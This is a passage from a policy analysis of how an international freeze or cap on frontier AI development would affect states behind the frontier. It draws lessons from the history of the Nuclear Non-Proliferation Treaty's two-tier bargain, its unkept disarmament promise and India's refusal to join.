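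However, Mali suffered because inventions spread slowly. A freeze would slow the invention of new models, but people in Mali could keep adopting existing ones. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and that fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. A lack of electricity, broadband and training probably limits what they gain from AI more than the wait for the next model does. A short freeze would therefore reduce growth less in the poorest states than in wealthy ones, which can put a new model to use within weeks.

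A long freeze is different, because it would delay medicines that better AI might find and that could save lives everywhere. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith counts the deaths that safe superintelligence could have prevented as a harm of waiting. On those simple assumptions, another year's delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to meet that threshold easily but is less sure about decades.

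Near-frontier states could also lose their chance to catch up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that Europe, Japan and others are at high risk of falling irretrievably behind, and that long development times make it especially dangerous to delay building their own capacity. A freeze that bound only the leaders would give these states time to build, but one that stopped their own projects would take that time away. Reed reports that Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in a podcast interview that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. A government two years into such a programme would have a lot to lose from a halt.

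Fear of dependence may push a government to hurry if it thinks it can still build a competitive model, or to want everyone else to slow down if it has given up hope. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says the forces driving the AI race include states that fear dependency. But Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers that misjudge AI could end up with an incentive to hinder its progress worldwide.

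Dependence could also become permanent. After Anthropic called for the option of a pause in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reported that one analyst had asked whether the company wanted to freeze competition to protect its position, and that others expected a pause to raise the barriers for newcomers. This worry applies even more to countries without a leading company. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that early leaders can keep their market through network effects and economies of scale after losing their technical advantage. If Peru's hospitals organise their records and routines around an American model, they may keep it even when a local one is just as good.

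### Why the design of the limit matters

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale of capability and the follower's best model scores 60. The effect on the gap depends on the rule:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform cap at 100 | Stays at 100 | May rise to 100 | Can close |
| Two-tier rule | Keeps 100 | Must stay at 60 | 40 |
| Everyone halts where they are | Stays at 100 | Stays at 60 | 40 |
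| Unrestrained race in which both double | 200 | 120 | 80 |

A halt in place leaves the follower exactly where a two-tier rule would, even though it looks fair because every state accepts the same duty to stop improving its models. Carlsmith mentions regimes that "simply freeze everyone in their existing place" as a way for democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian rivals. For a state at 60 behind a leader at 100, preserving the leader's lead is the problem. Before its government backs a pause, it needs to know whether the pause forbids only models above 100 or any model better than its own.

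*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader. If both pause, the gap in capability stays fixed. If only the leader pauses, the follower catches up in 12 months. It takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. The model is about two rivals like the United States and China. Brazil would start much further back, so it would need a longer cap to catch up.

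A ceiling on AI performance helps a state that is behind because it stops the leaders from using cheaper training to stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let small developers match performance that others have already reached, but they also let the richest developers reach higher performance, so the leaders normally stay ahead. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, they can't improve further, and the others can catch up.

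A compute cap is only a rough substitute for such a ceiling, since leaders with better methods can keep improving under it. The follower is allowed to use as much compute as the leader, but this closes only the part of the gap due to compute.

A follower also needs time to catch up. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Progress might well be slower during a pause, because developers would have fewer experiments to learn from. A six-month freeze would therefore do little for most states that hope to catch up.

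However, a follower can't rise from 60 to 100 without more chips and data centres. A treaty could permit it to train a larger model and still deny it the hardware it needs. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also restrict who may own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips and the means of making them. If a treaty froze the world's computing capacity as it is now distributed, all the states behind the frontier would share roughly 18% of it.

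Secrecy could have a similar effect. In the simplest version of Gan's model, where research speeds are constant, a follower would need one year to catch a halted leader if it could copy, and about two and a half years if it could copy nothing. Yet a freeze probably needs some controls on hardware and on the spread of methods, because inspectors can't check a cap if anyone can buy chips unobserved and train efficiently on a few of them. Those controls can turn a uniform cap into a two-tier rule, because they also slow followers that are trying to catch up.

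### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration. It assumes that a catastrophe is worth 0 to a state and happens with probability c in a race and c′ under a freeze. If there is no catastrophe, the state expects benefits worth V from the race and F under the freeze. It prefers the freeze when

(1 − c′) × F > (1 − c) × V, which is the same as F/V > (1 − c)/(1 − c′)

With c = 20% and c′ = 5%, the threshold is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so the state would accept a freeze that reduced its benefits by up to about 16%. With c = 5% and c′ = 1%, it would accept a loss of only about 4%. The table adds three pairs of risks from published models.

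| Risk in a race (c) | Risk under a freeze (c′) | Threshold for F/V | Largest acceptable loss | Where the risks come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.96 | 4% | Illustration |
| 15% | 0% | 0.85 | 15% | Roussel and colleagues |
| 20% | 5% | 0.84 | 16% | Illustration |
| 40% | 10% | 0.67 | 33% | Gan's bargaining game |
| 80% | 27% | 0.27 | 73% | Gan's simulation of a 12-month mutual pause |

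*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) bases its 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

The risk under a freeze is even harder to estimate than the risk in a race, because it includes what happens after the freeze ends. Gan simulates a 24-month mutual pause and finds a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends once the first country safely reaches the most advanced AI in the simulation. If the second country's programme stays dangerous until it gets there too, the chance is 79%. A government that expects a freeze only to delay catastrophe should give up almost nothing for it.

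Two governments can disagree about a freeze even if they want the same things. If Norway's leaders put c at 20% and Nigeria's put it at 5%, Norway would favor a freeze that took away a tenth of each country's benefits, and Nigeria would oppose it. More evidence about the risk might help them agree, but more computing capacity would not unless it lowered Nigeria's losses to under 4%.

They might also disagree about whether a freeze would help them catch up. If a government believes a uniform cap would let its companies draw level with American ones, F could be larger than V. The government would then favour the cap even if it thought the cap would not change the risk of catastrophe. If it instead expects a two-tier rule or a shortage of chips, F could be half of V, and only the last risk in the table would make the freeze worthwhile.

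Fear of domination lowers V. Suppose a state expects benefits of 100 from a race that ends peacefully and 30 if the winner dominates it, and puts the chance of domination at one in four. V is 82.5. Even with the low risks of 5% and 1%, the state would accept any freeze worth more than about 79, which is 21% less than the peaceful outcome. In this example, the danger from the winner matters more than the danger from AI itself. But the calculation assumes that the freeze removes the threat of domination. A two-tier rule that left the leader with its advantage would lower F as well.

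The model treats a state as a single calculating person, but no government acts like one. Before an election, a minister can show voters a new data centre more easily than a catastrophe that was avoided. Roussel and colleagues note that elections reward short-term decisions that may go against a country's long-term interest. The model also leaves out status. India's government might reject a rule that ranks the country below China even if Indians would be richer and safer under it.

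The largest omission is the temptation to free-ride on other states' restraint. If a freeze holds without a given state, that state gets the lower risk c′ and keeps whatever it gains from staying outside.

A state that is behind but could still win the race has a strong temptation to keep racing. Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. In one scenario, the frontrunner pauses out of caution and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. When the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, their formula implies that two equal rivals will each join the other in a pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a laggard far behind, catastrophe must be about 4.2 times as bad, or about 2.6 times if the winner's advantage is 30% smaller. This is one reason why sharing benefits might make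 a freeze easier to accept.

Most states behind the frontier have no such chance of winning, and the temptation for them is money. A small country could not restart the race with its own models, but it could rent land and electricity to an American company for a training run that the treaty would forbid in the United States.

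## Why did most states accept a nuclear treaty that ranked them below five others?

Most states have already accepted a two-tier rule for one dangerous technology. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids every other member to have them. It has more than 190 members, and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. If governments joined because they liked the terms, good terms might also win support for limits on AI, but they may achieve less if governments joined mainly because the superpowers pressed them.

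### What each side promised

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the full text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Seven of the treaty's eleven articles contain most of the bargain.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | They may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to acquire them |
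| II | All other members | They may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Mainly the non-nuclear members | They accept safeguards, and no member may supply them with nuclear material without safeguards |
| IV | All members | They keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can must help others to develop it |
| VI | All members | They negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |
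| IX | All members | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 |
| X | All members | They may leave on three months' notice, and decide after 25 years how long the treaty continues |

The treaty restricts the five nuclear powers much less than its other members. Article I bars the five from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, but not from building more for themselves. Members without nuclear weapons, such as Canada, must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that no material is diverted to weapons. The treaty does not require the United States to accept them.

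In return, the non-nuclear members got a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Article V offered them nuclear explosives for civilian purposes such as excavation, at a price that excluded research costs. Article VI, on disarmament, is much vaguer. It sets no deadline and no number of warheads, and the nuclear states' failure to disarm later became the main grievance against the treaty.

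The date in Article IX determines which members count as nuclear-weapon states. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964 and so qualified. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, despite the arsenal it has built since. Members can hardly change the date, because any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states. An AI treaty could sort countries in the same way if it exempted those whose companies had trained a model above a certain size by a set date.

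Article X gave members without nuclear weapons some protection against a bad deal. A government can leave if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The article also limited the treaty's initial term to 25 years, so the five nuclear states could not count on permanent acceptance of their position, at least until members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

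### How non-nuclear states changed the text

Neither superpower's first draft of the treaty had an article on disarmament. The United States presented its draft on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented its own on 24 September. They disagreed mainly about NATO, because the United States was considering a shared nuclear force that would include West Germany.

On 19 November 1965 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), which set out five principles for the negotiators. The second was that the treaty should have an acceptable balance of "mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Shaker (1980), an Egyptian delegate to the talks, organises his history of the whole negotiation, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, around the five principles. He connects Articles IV and V to the demand for balance.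 Article VI reflects another principle, that the treaty should be a step towards disarmament. The other three were that the treaty should have no loopholes, that its provisions should be workable, and that states should keep the right to set up regional nuclear-free zones.

A disarmament committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, worked out the treaty's details. Eight of its members belonged to neither country's alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Conference of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament* (1966) records that the eight submitted a joint memorandum on a complete test ban on 17 August 1966 and another on non-proliferation two days later. They wanted tangible steps to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles, either with the treaty or soon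 after it.

They got part of this. When the superpowers agreed on identical drafts on 24 August 1967, disarmament appeared only in the preamble. Mexico then proposed an article on it, and the next version, of 18 January 1968, included one. But the article only imposed a duty to negotiate, which was a much smaller concession from the superpowers than a test ban or a cut in stockpiles.

Some of the industrial allies bargained over other terms. West Germany and Italy already had inspections under Euratom, the European nuclear agency, and did not want the IAEA to replace them. Article III therefore lets states conclude safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States". Japan wanted inspections no more burdensome than those of its European competitors. These governments expected to sell reactors and fuel, so they cared a good deal about how inspectors would treat their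 industries. Italy and West Germany also objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, which is why the final treaty had the 25-year limit.

Non-nuclear states had less success in getting security assurances. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive notes that India, other non-aligned states, Italy and Japan had all raised the issue, and that the United States preferred to deal with it outside the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, broadly agreed. The result was Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968, which said that the Council would have to act at once if anyone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons, though an attacker with a veto could block any action.

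The General Assembly endorsed the treaty that month. The roll call published by the IAEA shows four votes against (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstentions, including France, India, Brazil and Argentina. Five of the eight non-aligned negotiators voted in favour, while Brazil, Burma and India abstained. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. A vote in favour did not guarantee restraint, since South Africa voted for the treaty and then built nuclear weapons while still outside it.

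### Why they joined

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, offers a simple way to compare the possible reasons. Suppose a state has a rival, and that having nuclear weapons when the rival does not is worth z to it. A weapons programme costs c. The state gets a for joining the treaty, and d is the harm that the superpowers would do to it if it stayed out. It joins when

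a + d ≥ z − c

If z is 10 and c is 6, rewards and threats must together be worth at least 4. A treaty worth 3 would fall short, but either an alliance guarantee or a threat worth 1 could make up the difference. The fact that a state joined therefore does not by itself show whether it was won over or pressured.

Verdier distinguishes three groups of states. Those with little to give up joined on the treaty's terms alone, others needed extra rewards or threats from a superpower, and the rest stayed out for decades or never joined. He then analysed the ratification dates of more than 140 states to see which conditions were associated with joining sooner.

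**Some states feared that their neighbours would acquire nuclear weapons.** In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He did not want to, but said the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. The treaty was attractive to a government in that position even without a reward, because giving up its own option to build nuclear weapons helped keep its neighbour from building them. Verdier's formula does not account for this, because in it the sum needed to persuade a state is the same whether or not its rival joins.

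But fear also kept some states out. A state in a long-running rivalry was 41% less likely to ratify at any given time than a similar state without one. There is weaker evidence that states ratified sooner once their neighbours had. A state with a dangerous neighbour had reason to want the treaty but also reason not to join first, as with India and Pakistan, neither of which has joined.

**Alliance guarantees.** A formal promise of defence from a superpower raised the rate of ratification by 71%. Norway, inside NATO, ruled out nuclear weapons early, while Sweden, outside it, kept a weapons programme until 1972. In Latin America, however, members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, joined more slowly than other states. Verdier has no ready explanation, but the region's own nuclear-free zone treaty of 1967 may have made the NPT seem less necessary to some of them.

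A guarantee of this kind was worth far more than Resolution 255, but the treaty did not provide one. The United States and the Soviet Union gave such guarantees to their allies, and a non-aligned state such as Ethiopia or Burma could not get one by ratifying.

Both superpowers pressed other states to accept the treaty. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb. The United States blocked the purchase by threatening to stop supplies for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country. Taiwan came under similar pressure in the mid-1970s. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes such persuasion and coercion, directed at allies as well as adversaries, as central to American policy for over seven decades. Much of the diplomacy was gentler. The US State Department used its *Aide-Memoire on the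 Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* to instruct embassies across Africa, Asia and Latin America to ask for support for the 1967 draft.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the idea of a fair bargain with that of a superpower cartel. In their model, most states would rather go without nuclear weapons than live in a world where everybody has them, so they comply willingly. A few want the weapons anyway, and the superpowers can coerce them only because the others need no coercion. The superpowers must also act together, because one that held back its own allies while its rival armed others would be at a disadvantage. Coe and Vaynman support the model with documents from the negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply.

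The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts the view that trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for Washington and China for Moscow, led the superpowers to support the treaty in the 1960s. Writing alongside Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, he argues that the Soviet Union's main concern was always Germany, and that both sides wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

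Nuti's evidence suggests that the superpowers applied pressure less consistently than the model implies. Moscow did not criticise India's test in 1974, and Washington later set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. But this only slightly weakens Coe and Vaynman's central claim, because the superpowers still cooperated on the cases that mattered most to them, above all West Germany.

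**Access to technology.** Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly. They had no nuclear rival, and membership gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. Verdier thinks some of them would have joined for much less than the treaty offered.

For states with larger nuclear plans, the threat of losing supplies may have mattered more than the promise of help. The United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, and they demanded the same full inspections from buyers outside the treaty as from members. Then the suppliers stopped cooperating, and France, West Germany and others were willing to build sensitive plants abroad. Between 1977 and 1991, states ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the periods before and after. Some of the decline could be because the most willing states had already joined, but that makes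 it harder to explain why the rate recovered in the 1990s, when the suppliers cooperated again. The Cold War ended at the same time, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated statistically.

### Whether membership changed what states did

Governments that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least reason to stay out of the treaty. Suppose 90 of 100 states do not want nuclear weapons and all 90 join, while the other ten stay out and five of them build a bomb. Half of the non-members and none of the members would then have nuclear weapons, even if the treaty had no effect.

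Verdier's results suggest that the objection is serious. Rich and populous states, which could most easily have afforded a weapons programme, were slower to ratify. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore overstate the treaty's effect, because some of the members' restraint came from poverty or lack of interest.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by using each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to take on such commitments. They then compared NPT members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Earlier research was divided. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, only six of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed found that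 membership was associated with less proliferation.

Membership could plausibly have an effect of its own, because inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and a treaty commitment can strengthen domestic opponents of a weapons programme. CSIS points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. But Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea broke their obligations as members, and North Korea tested a bomb after it left.

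Correcting for a general willingness to sign treaties may not be enough, because a government can have secret reasons to want or not want a bomb. Hardly any states remain outside the NPT to compare with members, and export controls hindered those that stayed out too. The bias can also make the treaty look weaker than it was. If pressure brought in states that wanted weapons, as in South Korea's case, members include some of the governments most tempted to build them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement together reduced proliferation substantially. The evidence for that combined effect is stronger than the evidence for the effect of signing alone.

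### How much was bargain and how much was power

The most important part of the bargain was mutual restraint, in which states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons if others did too. This explains Sweden's decision to join better than any threat does, and Coe and Vaynman's model depends on most states wanting this restraint. Reactor fuel and the promise of disarmament made membership easier to defend at home, but states like Bolivia gave up so little by joining that they would have accepted almost any terms.

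Power explains which states ended up in the upper tier and why some of the most capable stayed in the lower one. South Korea gave up its plutonium plant because it depended on American troops and supplies. Even the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 owed much to power. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* argues that the end of the Cold War left hold-outs with no rival superpower to turn to, which let Washington entrench a regime widely considered unjust. The cooperation that made such pressure possible is now weaker. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that competition between the great powers was eroding it.

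A two-tier rule for AI would offer states behind the frontier much less mutual restraint than the NPT did. In 1968 many governments feared that a neighbour would get the bomb, and the NPT bound that neighbour. The frontier AI systems that endanger Sweden or Bolivia come mostly from American and Chinese companies, which a two-tier rule would leave free to continue. A uniform cap or a pause that bound those companies would be closer to what Erlander wanted from the treaty.

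## What did the unkept disarmament promise do to the nuclear treaty?

More than half a century after the treaty came into force, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons, yet only one of the other members has left. Members have shown their resentment over disarmament mainly by refusing to add to the treaty, for example by rejecting compulsory stricter inspections. India, which never joined, used the treaty's unfairness to justify its nuclear tests, although its secret papers from 1968 cast doubt on how much that argument mattered.

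### What Article VI requires

Article VI requires negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", but also on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional weapons. A nuclear power can therefore argue that it keeps the promise as long as it negotiates, or that it can give up its warheads only when every country gives up its tanks and bombers. Some governments foresaw these arguments. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), a top-secret note by India's representative at the talks, lists a proposal from West Germany and Brazil to separate nuclear from general disarmament and to name specific steps, such as a halt to underground tests. The superpowers kept the looser text.

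In 1996 the International Court of Justice read the duty more strictly, holding unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. The opinion was only advisory, and Singh (1998) complained in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that the other nuclear powers had all decried it.

American officials usually point to the large cuts they have made. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, 16 years after the treaty came into force, and the total at the start of 2026 at roughly 12,187, a fall of 83%. But most of the fall happened in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for such huge arsenals, so Article VI probably had little to do with it. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states own 96% of the remaining warheads.

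The number of usable nuclear weapons has started to rise again. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to an estimated 9,745, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Part of the increase comes from better information about Russia. China's arsenal grew from around 600 to 620, and Britain announced a higher ceiling for its own in 2021. The world total, which includes retired warheads, is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling theirs. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

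Most critics care less about how many weapons a nuclear power has than about whether it intends to keep them. The Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* notes that non-nuclear states give more weight to policies that suggest a nuclear power will keep its weapons for good. The United States does badly by that standard. Its new land-based missiles are late, so it expects to keep the current ones in service until at least 2050.

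### The 1995 extension and the conferences that followed

The treaty's 25-year term gave the non-nuclear members the most leverage they ever had. When it ended in 1995, they could have extended the treaty for a fixed period and made the next extension depend on progress with disarmament. Instead they extended it indefinitely in return for political promises. The nuclear powers were to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996, start talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, and make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The conference also called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which mattered most to Arab members because Israel is outside the treaty.

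The promise with a set date, a treaty banning nuclear tests, came closest to being kept. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

Members meet every five years to review the treaty and normally adopt a final document only by consensus. Since 1995, they have often failed to agree on one.

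| Year | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Indefinite extension | The test ban followed in 1996 but is not in force |
| 2000 | Thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament | Some taken, others incomplete or never begun |
| 2005 | No agreed document | Members disagreed about the promises of 2000, among other things |
| 2010 | A plan with 22 disarmament actions | Five carried out by 2015 |
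| 2015 | No agreed document | The United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No agreed document | Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied |
| 2026 | No agreed document | The United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran |

The thirteen steps of 2000 included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. They also called for preserving a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. The count of five actions out of 22 comes from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, quotes it as evidence that detailed roadmaps achieve little while governments still value nuclear weapons.

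None of the last three conferences broke down over disarmament itself. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) thinks the quarrels over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts. The 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, supports this view.

According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American diplomats insisted that the draft include a line that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward.

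By then the draft had lost most of what the non-nuclear states wanted. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that between the first version and the fourth, drafters removed or weakened references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals, the call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the fourth version. If Iran had given way, the conference would have counted as a success, though the nuclear powers would have promised very little.

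The United States then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process. Russia and China opposed this, so even the procedure for holding the nuclear powers to account did not change. The next review is due in 2031.

### India's refusal

India helped start the negotiations for the treaty it later rejected. In March 1964 its delegate in Geneva, V.C. Trivedi, called for a ban on making, acquiring or transferring nuclear weapons. *NPT@50*, a study by the Indian defence institute IDSA, recounts that India asked the General Assembly to take up the subject that October, six days before China's first test. India and the other non-aligned negotiators then pressed for the principles of Resolution 2028.

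India wanted three things from the treaty that it did not get. First, it wanted the nuclear powers to stop adding to their arsenals. Second, it wanted a credible guarantee against nuclear attack. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and in 1967 its envoy toured the major capitals seeking such a guarantee. Third, it wanted the right to set off nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The United States offered to carry out such explosions as a commercial service, which Husain dismissed as "atomic apartheid" three decades before Singh's article made a similar phrase famous.

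India explained its abstention in June 1968 by complaining that the treaty did not bind both sides equally and that Article VI was an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". The criticism was fair, but India's secret papers show that a better article would not have changed its decision.

In the April note, Husain told his government that its demand that the nuclear powers halt their own build-up was "purely tactical" and carried little conviction. He also advised against making too much of the Chinese threat in public, because the nuclear powers might respond with stronger security assurances and India would then lose a reason for not signing. Nine days later, P.N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, told the delegation in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968) to vote for any amendments that strengthened disarmament and then to explain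 that they did not go far enough. He added that it was "safe to predict that they will not" go far enough.

Indian officials probably did find the treaty unjust, but they also wanted to keep their options open, and the injustice gave them a respectable reason to do so. The IDSA study goes a little too far when it concludes that idealism was a cover for national interest. Haksar was writing to the prime minister in secret, with no audience to impress, and he still described a refusal to sign as a protest against the arms race. He claimed India's right to nuclear weapons but called having them "neither necessary nor desirable".

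India used the option in 1974 with a test it called a peaceful explosion. Husain had warned in 1968 that the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable".

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the 1998 tests

On 11 and 13 May 1998 India tested five more devices, and Pakistan tested its own before the end of the month. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the Indian tests in *Foreign Affairs* that autumn. He argued that India could leave its nuclear option unused as long as the world had not formally accepted nuclear weapons. The treaty's extension in 1995 made the privilege of the five recognized nuclear powers permanent. The 1996 test ban then threatened to take India's option away, because the ban could not enter into force without India, which therefore came under heavy pressure to sign. Meanwhile China was helping Pakistan to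 build a bomb, and most developed countries had nuclear protection. Singh called this arrangement "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

Much of this would still have been true if members had extended the treaty for only another 25 years. China would still have had its weapons, and Pakistan would still have had Chinese help. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes India's tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public wish for international recognition. A critic in *Himal Southasian* rejected even the security motive, arguing that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier. The critic also argued that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the decision to test.

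Singh's argument is most convincing on timing. A government that has kept an option open for decades has a reason to use it once a permanent ban seems close. India's leaders had that reason to test nuclear weapons in 1998, whether or not they cared about Article VI. Similarly, a near-frontier state that expected a strict compute cap might rush to complete a large training run before it took effect.

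In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, exempted India from a rule that normally requires buyers outside the five recognised nuclear powers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. The exemption let India buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and opening only its civilian plants to inspectors.

India's exemption weakened one of the treaty's few material rewards for giving up the bomb, though supporters could point out that more Indian reactors came under inspection. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center lists the relaxed American terms for India among the policies that have harmed non-proliferation. The exemption also did not reconcile India to the treaty. According to the IDSA, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh still called it "unequal and discriminatory" and ruled out signing it.

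### Whether members acted on the grievance

India never joined the treaty, so its tests are weak evidence of how members react to a broken promise. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviews the arguments that disarmament affects non-proliferation. The effect could be direct, if the nuclear powers' behaviour led another state to build a bomb, or indirect, if resentful states refused to help enforce the treaty against others. Some critics expect the opposite effect, because allies that rely on American nuclear protection might want their own weapons if the United States disarmed. Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would help non-proliferation, but only modestly.

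There is little evidence that the unkept promise has directly caused states to leave the treaty. North Korea left during a confrontation with the United States over its weapons programme. The leaders of Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have each threatened to leave, but none had left when the members met in 2026. The European Leadership Network points out that experts have predicted the treaty's collapse since the 1960s, and that its membership grew even after conferences that failed. That was before the 2022 and 2026 conferences failed, but the treaty still had 191 parties in May 2026.

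The most likely reason members stay is that leaving would not hurt the states that broke the promise. If Peru withdrew because the United States still has about 5,000 warheads, the United States would lose nothing, and Peru's neighbours would wonder what it was planning. Most members also still benefit from the mutual restraint that led them to join.

The indirect link has better support. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997 to give inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. Most members have accepted it, but it remains voluntary. Non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers ask them to accept new duties, such as the Protocol or limits on making nuclear fuel, without having kept their own promise to disarm. Knopf draws on psychological research showing that people react strongly to unfair treatment.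 He thinks governments may therefore withhold cooperation even though they too would suffer if another country got the bomb.

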